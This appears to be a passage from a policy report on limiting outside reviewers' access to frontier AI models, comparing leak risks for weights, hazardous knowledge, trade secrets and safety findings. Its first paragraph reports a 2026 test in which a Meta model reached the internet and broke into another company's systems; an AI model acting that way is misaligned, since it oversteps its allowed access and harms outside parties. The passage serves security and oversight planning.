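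Reviewers can also lose control of a model without leaking anything. In August 2026 Meta said that Irregular, an outside company that tests its models, had set up a test incorrectly and let a model reach the internet, where it broke into another company's systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta comparing the incident with earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each additional site that runs a dangerous model, whether a reviewer's or a developer's, adds some risk of this kind.

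There are too few of these cases, and companies differ too much in what they disclose, to tell whether reviewers or employees leak more often. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that ordinary precautions, such as recording which files each person opens, can limit them. The 2026 incidents suggest that such precautions matter at least as much as the number of reviewers, since having fewer evaluators would not have protected METR's stolen key.

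### Why one pool size does not suit every secret

Developers often discuss access as if it were a single thing, but the harm from a leak depends on what gets out.

| Material | Harm if it leaks | Suitable pool |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, permanently | Almost nobody outside should hold a copy, though many people can study the model remotely |
| Hazardous knowledge, such as a working method for making a pathogen | Could help someone cause mass deaths, and nobody can recall it | A few specialists, each of whom sees only what they need |
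| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals gain and the company loses money, though the secret loses value with time | A moderate number of reviewers without ties to rivals |
| Safety findings | Attackers could exploit a flaw before the developer repairs it; otherwise mainly embarrassment | Small until the repair, then the public |

For model weights, n is the number of people who could copy them, not the number who use the model. A reviewer who works through a query interface or a secure enclave barely adds to n.

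The argument for a very small pool is strongest for hazardous knowledge. In the earlier example, if 50 employees know a dangerous method, telling 400 reviewers raises the yearly risk of a leak by 31 percentage points. Telling the same reviewers a training secret that 2,000 employees know raises it by about four percentage points, and a leak would do mostly commercial harm. A developer that let 400 reviewers see everything would be reckless with the method, but limiting all access to six people would give up a great deal of scrutiny to protect secrets that half the company already knows.

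Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to choose reviewers carefully than to limit their number. The main danger is that knowledge reaches a competitor, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could pass it on accidentally. A historian of industrial accidents with no other AI clients may be safer than a leading evaluator who visits three rival laboratories.

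Safety findings are sensitive for a shorter time. If 450 people know about a flaw in a company's monitoring, the chance of a leak is 36% over a year but only 11% over three months. Fixing the flaw quickly can therefore protect the company about as well as excluding most of the reviewers. The experts Hurel and colleagues consulted rated access to test results among the least risky kinds of access overall but gave it a high rating for accidental exposure, so reviewers still need to store the results carefully until the flaw is fixed.

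A single report may contain all of these except the weights, so developers need to sort it passage by passage. They will sometimes be tempted to label an embarrassing finding as hazardous, so a reviewer with no commercial interest in the labels should check them. If that reviewer already has access to the full report, the check adds no one to the pool.
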